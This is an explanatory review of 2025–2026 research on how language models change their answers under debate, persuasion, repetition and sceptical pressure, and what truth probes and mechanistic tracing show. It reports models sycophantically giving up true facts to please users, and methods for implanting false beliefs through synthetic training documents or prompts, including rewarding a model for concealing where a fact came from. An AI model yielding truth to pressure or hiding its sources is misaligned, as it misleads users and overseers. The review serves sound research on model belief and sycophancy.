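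In an older experiment, described in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told models what share of their "peers" had given the opposite answer to questions about green energy. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so when a minority disagreed. Some of the questions asked whether the model personally valued promoting green energy. Other people's disagreement can be evidence about a fact, such as a shop's opening hours, but it is hardly evidence about what you value. At least on those questions, the change looks like conformity. It may not even be a concession if the models were simulating a typical member of the group.

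### Debate, persuasion and reading

In a debate, a model is given reasons as well as put under pressure. In November 2025, Geng and colleagues measured how models changed after four activities. In debates, two models argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model tried to convince the other over ten rounds, using facts, values, social norms, empathy or the opinions of high-status people. In the other two activities, a model read long political texts or researched a topic on the web, and nobody argued with it.

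Before and after each activity, the researchers asked the model for its position and had it choose an action that implied a position, often by selecting a software tool. Another model judged which position the action reflected. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of stated positions that changed, and the second is the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
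|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

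All six date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The debates and the reading also used different questions, so the table doesn't show that arguing moves a model more than reading does.

GPT-5's actions changed in about 40% of cases, so it was probably doing more than politely conceding points to its opponent. We would expect a mere concession to change only its statements. But its statements did change more often than its actions, especially when the other model used facts. In debates, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed much more often than its statements. A person whose actions changed while their stated opinion stayed the same would be a good candidate for Schwitzgebel's in-between believing.

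Even if the same percentage of a model's statements and actions change, say 40%, the changes could be in mostly different cases. Only changes in the same cases would suggest that one belief caused both.

The persuasion technique had surprisingly little effect on actions. GPT-5's stated positions changed in 72.7% of cases when the other model used facts and in 60.8% when it appealed to values, but its actions changed in 40% to 44% of cases whichever technique was used. Stated positions also tended to shift early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Other things being equal, someone convinced by a good fact in the second round should start acting on it then.

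The models may still have changed some of their answers for good reasons. Half of the questions in the debates and persuasion were about whether to help with a request that might be harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused, and Geng and colleagues think this made it more likely to persuade its opponent that the request was dangerous. If the request was dangerous, the opponent was right to change its position.

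After reading a political text, models shifted their stated positions toward its politics. To test whether specific passages caused the shift, the researchers blacked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, up to 200 at a time, and had Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 read the rest. This didn't consistently reduce the shift, and giving the models only the related sentences didn't reliably reproduce it. The models seem to have picked up a general outlook from the text rather than a specific argument on an issue such as gun control, which is evidence against their having been convinced.

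This doesn't rule out conviction, because the researchers selected sentences by their similarity to the question. A chapter on the dangers of rapid social change could give a reader a reason to oppose a plastic bag ban without mentioning plastic bags.

### False arguments repeated over several turns

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models up to four successive messages in favour of a wrong answer. The 1,236 yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a post was hateful. GPT-4o wrote the messages, which relied on repetition, argument, credibility or emotion.

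After each message, the researchers asked the original question again as a separate yes-or-no question and left this exchange out of the later conversation. A model could therefore reject the message in its reply and still count as having changed its answer, or the reverse. This is a better measure than the reply alone, but the persuader's messages were still in the context window, so it differs from asking a person in private.

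The models varied widely. GPT-4o-mini resisted all four messages on 71.7% of questions on average, and Llama 3.2 3B on 3.5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changes came after the first message. Larger models were not always more resistant. Qwen 2.5 7B resisted on 49.3% of questions, and Qwen 2.5 72B on 32.5%. All six models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

Models resisted persuasion least on medical questions, on average 18.0% of the time, compared with 43.5% on general knowledge. This could mean they were responding to reasons. Someone who knows little about a drug *should* be easier to persuade about it than about the capital of France, and a reader who can't check an invented statistic may be convinced by it. Huang and colleagues also added statistics to the messages. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's resistance then fell from 42.9% to 28.2%, as one would expect if it took the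 figures for evidence. But Llama 3.2 3B became more resistant when the persuader used statistics, and also when the persuader was polite.

Huang and colleagues then asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. Psychologists have found that expressing an attitude repeatedly can make people hold it more firmly, but asking the models for ratings lowered their average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. When a model eventually gave up a right answer, its confidence typically started at about 4.2 and fell with each message. The messages mostly repeat themselves, and hearing the same person make the same claim a fourth time adds almost no evidence, so this gradual decline is harder to justify than it would be if each message brought new evidence.

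The overall figures average over all four kinds of appeal, so they mix arguments with repetition and emotion. They show that the messages influenced the models well beyond their replies to the persuader, but not that reasons caused this influence.

### Giving up basic facts

Sokol and colleagues chose facts about which a short conversation should hardly ever change anyone's mind. The October 2026 version of their paper uses five: the Earth is round, people have landed on the moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is real, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

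The conversations lasted up to twenty turns and combined four kinds of challenge, none of which contained evidence about the fact itself. The challenges appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a language model can know anything, used the model's earlier admissions against it, or criticised how it argued.

They ran five fresh conversations for each model and fact, and counted the model as giving up the fact if it did so at any point in any of them. Giving up meant either endorsing the falsehood or openly suspending judgement. This "any-run" criterion is enough to show that a model's commitment isn't unshakeable, but it says nothing about how often the model fails. Five conversations of twenty turns contain a hundred replies. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of a lapse, there would be a 63% chance of at least one. (The replies in a conversation aren't independent, and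 the researchers used the least random setting, so the real chances are unknown.)

The earlier models usually abandoned the fact within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were often enough. Several of the later models resisted such appeals. They pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create, rejected the user's premise, and kept to the fact even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way only after the user argued about what a language model can know, or described and criticised how they debated.

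In these later failures, the model often first conceded a general point about itself, for instance that its confidence is "merely distributional weight", a matter of statistics in its training data. The user then argued that such confidence couldn't justify any particular claim, and the model eventually stopped arguing that the Earth is round.

The first step is roughly true, but the second doesn't follow. A thermometer's reading is just the expansion of a liquid, but we rely on it because the liquid expands when the temperature rises. The reliability of a model's answer that the Earth is round depends on whether so much text would say so if the Earth were flat. Likewise, most people learned from others that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and would have believed it of Barcelona if everyone had said so.

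A model that suspended judgement because of the sceptical argument might have been convinced by it, since even a bad argument can convince. But the argument doesn't support saying that the Earth is flat, because a model that can't know anything about the Earth's shape has no more reason to call it flat than round. If a model ends up asserting that the Earth is flat, this suggests that it was at least partly accommodating the user. Sokol and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were endorsements of the falsehood and how many were suspensions of judgement.

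One of their examples shows why it is hard to tell whether a model believes what it has agreed to. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp on a ceiling. Both a believer and a storyteller would draw consequences from the claim in this way.

Sokol and colleagues observe that the models kept to a fact while they had a rebuttal and dropped it when they had none left. People often keep a belief even when they can't answer the argument against it. David Hume admitted that he couldn't answer his own sceptical arguments, then dined and played backgammon as if he had never thought of them. Sokol and colleagues predict that humans given the same script would more often concede the argument and keep the fact. None of the models did this when they gave up, but nobody has yet run the comparison with humans. If the prediction is right, these models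 may be too responsive to arguments, because they give a clever argument they can't answer more weight than everything else they have read about the Earth.

### Whether the source makes a difference

The clearest evidence that models respond to something besides pressure comes from varying who makes a claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the newest models in any of these experiments. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim for a plausible wrong answer, and varied whether it came from the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources.

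The models followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When the researchers stated how often a source had been right, the models followed more accurate sources more often, as they should according to Bayes' rule. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. Most models also responded similarly whether a lookup tool returned the answer or the user merely reported that it had, so the apparent evidence seems to have mattered more than who delivered it.

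Models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They may have been deferring to the user, or treating a volunteered answer as a sign that the user had some reason for it.

To separate these possibilities, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. Kelman had tested students' agreement with a powerful speaker in much the same way. The models followed the user's false claim about equally often in both conditions, which counts against the idea that they agreed only to please the user. But the researchers also told the models in both conditions that the score depended only on being correct, which may have removed much of the incentive to please. A model that learned to agree with users in training might also keep doing so when the user won't see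 the answer.

These results come closest to showing conviction, because the models' answers depended on how reliable the source was, which bears on whether an answer is true. But they don't establish conviction. A model could adopt a reliable source's answer for a quiz without drawing any further conclusions from it. Each prompt also started a new conversation, so no model had to retract an answer after learning that its source was unreliable.

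Shapira and colleagues also compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a source that seemed trustworthy. This time, the model had first got half of the questions wrong, and on those the user or source supplied the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 does much better by the usual measure of sycophancy, but it also missed many corrections that it should have accepted. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them and gave far too much weight to users who gave no support for their answers.

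Telling models not to be sycophantic made them less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow a reliable source, and the two effects were closely correlated. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on four small models. It tests each model with both a challenge without evidence and a note containing real evidence, so a model can't pass just by keeping its original answer. It also presents the same evidence as the user's own opinion, to check that the model responds to the content regardless of who supplies it.

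Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with a different instruction. They gave models ten worked examples in which the model asks what its answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, then answers from general knowledge. This brought most models' scores close to zero. When they then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidence for or against the claims in the debate questions, it still changed its answers accordingly. They ran this check on only one model, but it suggests that a model can learn to ignore how certain a user sounds while still considering what the user says.

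## What changes inside a model when its answer changes

When an assistant switches its answer from "closed" to "open", it may have changed only what it says, or it may also have changed some internal record of which statements are true. Researchers can look for the second kind of change with truth probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. They have used these probes after long conversations, during role-play and after retraining, and the results differ considerably.

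### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, twice each, first with "yes" filled in as its answer and then with "no". The probes learned to tell the factual answers from the false ones.

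Lampinen and colleagues then told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with absurd answers, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe's readings reversed, so it now classified false answers as factual. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one, since Gemma is unlikely to have revised its view of the world in three exchanges. The researchers therefore trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, so that a probe had to track the facts whichever answer the instructions called for.

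They summarise the readings with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here *q* is a question, *a*⁺ is its factual answer, *a*⁻ is its false answer, and φ is the probe's score, which is higher the more factual an answer looks. The sum covers all the questions in a set. If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the false answers score higher overall than the factual ones.

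The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation | Margin after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either | Roughly preserved |
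| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

The model's answers and the internal readings changed together, mainly on the subject under discussion. Lampinen and colleagues count "no" as the factual answer when they ask Gemma whether it has conscious experiences. Some philosophers would dispute this, but the chakra questions gave the same result. The readings also reversed when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

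Fiction had much less effect. The readings hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and they moved only somewhat after one about a language model that becomes conscious.

In another test, Gemma played both sides of a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side it was playing. People who find an argument convincing don't change their minds every time the other person speaks. Lampinen and colleagues think the readings follow the role the model is playing rather than a more fundamental change in its beliefs.

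### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play fifteen characters. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They matched these with other false statements, on similar topics, that the character would have rejected. If playing Darwin changes what a model treats as true, the model should start to treat Darwin's mistakes as truer than the other falsehoods.

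They produced the characters in four ways. The first was to describe the character in a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. The second was to put up to 32 biographical facts in the context window, and the third was to fine-tune the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. The fourth and most thorough, Open Character Training, trains the model to prefer answers that fit a short constitution setting out the character's manner and worldview, then trains it further on descriptions of itself written in character.

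The comparison case was *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Here the examples were bad medical advice.

They rescaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they made it look as if the model had just asserted a falsehood, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the falsehood. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

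| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After simple fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. It often did so while still speaking as the character, so a loss of the persona does not fully explain the change.

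Prompting also changed the model's speech far more than its internal readings. With a system prompt, Llama always identified itself as the character. The probe's scores fell for every kind of statement, even true ones. On the probe's original scale, they fell by 0.91 for falsehoods the character would have believed and by 1.88 for the matched falsehoods. The character's mistakes therefore scored as less false than other falsehoods, but the prompt did not make them score as true.

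The challenge is an imperfect test of belief, because hearing that many experts disagree is a reason to be less sure. When challenged on true statements that its character would have accepted, even the simply fine-tuned model defended them only 64.9% of the time. By that standard, the character-trained model held its falsehoods about as firmly as the simply fine-tuned model held truths. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

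The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The 0.12 for character training is how much more the character's mistakes rose than the matched falsehoods did. At a later layer, the same measure gives a clearer contrast, with 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for simple fine-tuning. The misaligned model's probe score covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. Some of these are value judgements, which a probe trained on plain facts may not handle well. More training does not fully explain the larger shift, because the misaligned models still changed more when Sturgeon and colleagues trained characters with the same method and the same number of examples.

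### Why the two results seem to conflict

Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation can reverse a probe's readings, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt barely changes them. The papers use different models, probes and contexts, but other experiments help separate the effects of these differences.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain the conflict. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) also used Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. They had another model write system prompts that made a single false fact as convincing as possible, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Ordinary truth probes then mostly classed the false fact as true and the real one as false, except when the falsehood was outrageous.

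Gemma's probe readings do not always reverse. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B and two other models short prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Their best probe still scored true answers above false ones at least 90% of the time on all three models.

The position of the statement doesn't seem to explain it either. Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's own turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, where the probe might have picked up how the model represents someone else's claim. But Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

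The most likely explanation is that the contexts contained different things. A prompt that describes Darwin's period and manner of speaking contains no argument that the aether exists. The conversation about chakras keeps returning to the disputed claims, and Slocum and colleagues wrote their prompts to support the disputed claims. Lampinen and colleagues also found little change on subjects that the conversations didn't touch. An instruction to be Darwin is also obviously a request to pretend, and obvious fiction had little effect on Gemma. A direct test would be to give Llama the conversation about chakras and use both kinds of probe on the model.

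### What probes cannot show

Even a reliable reversal has two possible explanations. The model may now treat different statements as true, or the direction that the probe measures may no longer represent truth, just as a full tank reads as empty if a mechanic swaps the wires on the fuel gauge. Lampinen and colleagues found something like the second case when they pushed Gemma's activations along a related direction. The push made the model more likely to answer "yes" before the conversation about chakras, but more likely to answer "no" after it.

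Probes can also detect things that usually go together with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes detect obedience by asking a model to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. They compared the readings for "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, and "[11]", which is obedient but wrong. All but one of the earlier probes they tested on Llama did worse than chance on such cases, meaning they mostly rated the obedient falsehood as truer. (The exception, a probe with a reversed scale, had failed elsewhere.) If the traveller asks the museum assistant to pretend, such a probe might rate "open" as true only because the traveller asked for that answer.

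Their own probe passed this test because they had trained it partly on cases where instructions called for a wrong answer. But passing the known tests doesn't guarantee that a probe has isolated truth. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for misleading properties, but ranked most answers backwards when the model had a false persona.

Persistence can also make a probe's results misleading. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and left it unchanged as the user went on talking. The probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer, whereas a measure of truth should have risen only when a wrong answer became right. Tran concludes that the score tracks how persistent an answer is in this model. The finding did not hold up on new questions for four other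 models, so it may not be general. Qwen's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even though the probability it gave to its own answer often rose.

A probe also measures a state without showing what produced it. To find out whether the notice *convinced* the assistant, researchers would have to vary the reasons, for example by revealing that the notice is five years old, and see whether the probe's reading changes accordingly.

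### The components behind agreement

Researchers can also trace where in the network a user's words take effect. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on science questions that a model answered correctly until the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)." They ran the model without the opinion and then with it, copied activations from the first run into the second, and checked which copies restored the right answer.

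In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model's answer didn't become fixed until layer 17 or later. A small group of attention heads carried the opinion, encoding the user's answer strongly and the correct one only weakly. Turning off a few of these heads removed most of the model's agreement with the user and left it almost as accurate as before on questions without an opinion.

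The heads responded to more than the letter "B". Eight of the ten most important ones were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". But when the user only expressed doubt and asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same. Several of the heads in this case strongly encoded the correct answer, apparently to suppress it. That looks more like a concession than a change of belief, because the network still represents the correct answer while giving it up.

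The case of the stated opinion is less clear. When a person learns something from a friend, some part of the brain must carry what the friend said, and blocking it would presumably bring back the old answer. Finding that part wouldn't show that the friend had failed to convince the person. It matters more whether the heads respond more strongly when the source is reliable or gives a better reason, and Chen and colleagues tested only opinions without reasons.

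In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions on which a passage had led a model to the wrong answer. The passages did offer reasons, or at least appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. In the middle layers, a few attention heads copied whichever option they attended to, and earlier heads steered their attention by picking out keywords in the passage, such as "Nigeria". When persuasion succeeded, the output of the main head jumped from one option to another, without a gradual loss of confidence.

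The jump is weak evidence about belief, since even a juror whose doubts grow slowly must vote either "guilty" or "not guilty". The role of keywords is stronger evidence that the models weren't convinced, because a model that reacts to "Nigeria" in much the same way whatever the argument is isn't following the argument. But the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the passage in writing.

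When a model reasons in writing, pressure from a user can instead change the reasoning, which then leads to a wrong answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) had five such models answer questions about images while a user insisted on a wrong answer. When the researchers gave the models back the reasoning the models had written without pressure, 79.2% of the answers that had followed the user on one set of maths problems became correct again.

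### Implanting facts by training

In the museum example, the developer retrains the assistant to change its answer. Slocum and colleagues tested how deep such a change can go. They had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. They trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and compared the result with those of prompting and directly editing the weights.

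They measured what they call belief depth, which covers whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it the same way it represents real knowledge. A model trained on the false baking temperature also used it when writing a program for a smart oven and when estimating how much a bakery should spend on repairs.

Prompted models also used their false facts in such tasks, but often abandoned them in a four-turn debate with another model. The models trained on documents usually kept theirs, and often tried to convince their opponent by citing details from the documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference.

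The method worked poorly for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems but could identify it as the error when asked to criticise a text. This is another case of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing.

Ordinary truth probes classed most of the implanted facts as true. For a harder test, the researchers trained a new probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the falsehoods, missing only some of the most plausible. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have detected something odd about the training documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

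This method requires a new round of training for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt. If the section says that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, the model should plan a trip to Canada's capital with the altitude in mind. It also has to treat the fact as its own knowledge and never mention the prompt.

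On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before training and 86% after training on ten thousand facts. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the activations in its middle layers into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when it processed a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, these words were no more common for false facts than for true ones. But the trained model still gave way to objections more easily than models trained on one fact at a time.

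Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores, but they warn that it may have taught the model to hide the source without believing the fact more. The reward also discourages one sign of conviction, since someone convinced by the museum's notice can normally say that the notice convinced them.

### Whether training can convince

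Training can give a model a state that plays much of the role of a belief, but being convinced also requires forming the belief because of the reasons offered. Slocum and colleagues did include reasons in their training documents, giving each false fact supporting evidence and a background story. The models also resisted false facts that conflicted with basic knowledge, as someone weighing the evidence would. But the same resistance would appear if training simply had more contrary text to overcome.

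One of their tests resembles the test for basing in which Nora tells Omar there is no gale warning. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Its belief in the implanted fact weakened only slightly, which suggests the belief didn't depend on trusting the documents. A defender could reply that the model had no memory of reading them, or that it now relied on other details it had learned from them.

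Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) gives reasons to the model it helps train. An earlier version listed principles, but this one explains why Claude should act in certain ways. For example, it asks Claude to prioritize, for now, not undermining human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

If Claude reads this argument in its context window, the argument could convince it in the same way that the notice could convince the museum assistant. Training Claude on the argument instead adjusts its weights to make certain text or behaviour more likely, and this could work even if the reasons were bad. Sturgeon and colleagues' character training also began with constitutions, and it left models defending Victorian errors. A model's firm commitment after such training is therefore no evidence that good reasons produced it.

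Still, training might instil the reason, the conclusion and the connection between them at once. On most accounts of what it is to base a belief on a reason, the reason can keep the belief in place even if something else first produced it. Many people grow up with a moral rule and only later come to hold it for a reason. Claude's support for oversight could likewise rest on the constitution's argument even if that argument never changed Claude's mind. We could then say that Claude believes something for a reason, but not that training convinced it.

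Developers could test whether the reasons given for a model's rules affect how it follows them by training two copies on the same rules, one with the real explanations and one with irrelevant explanations of the same length. If both copies followed the rules equally well in unfamiliar cases, the real explanations would probably have made no difference. Developers could also ask the trained model how much oversight would be appropriate if researchers could reliably verify a model's values. If its view rests on the stated reason for oversight, it should answer that less would be needed. However, developers may not want the model's behaviour to change as readily as its answer, because any user could claim that the verification had already happened.
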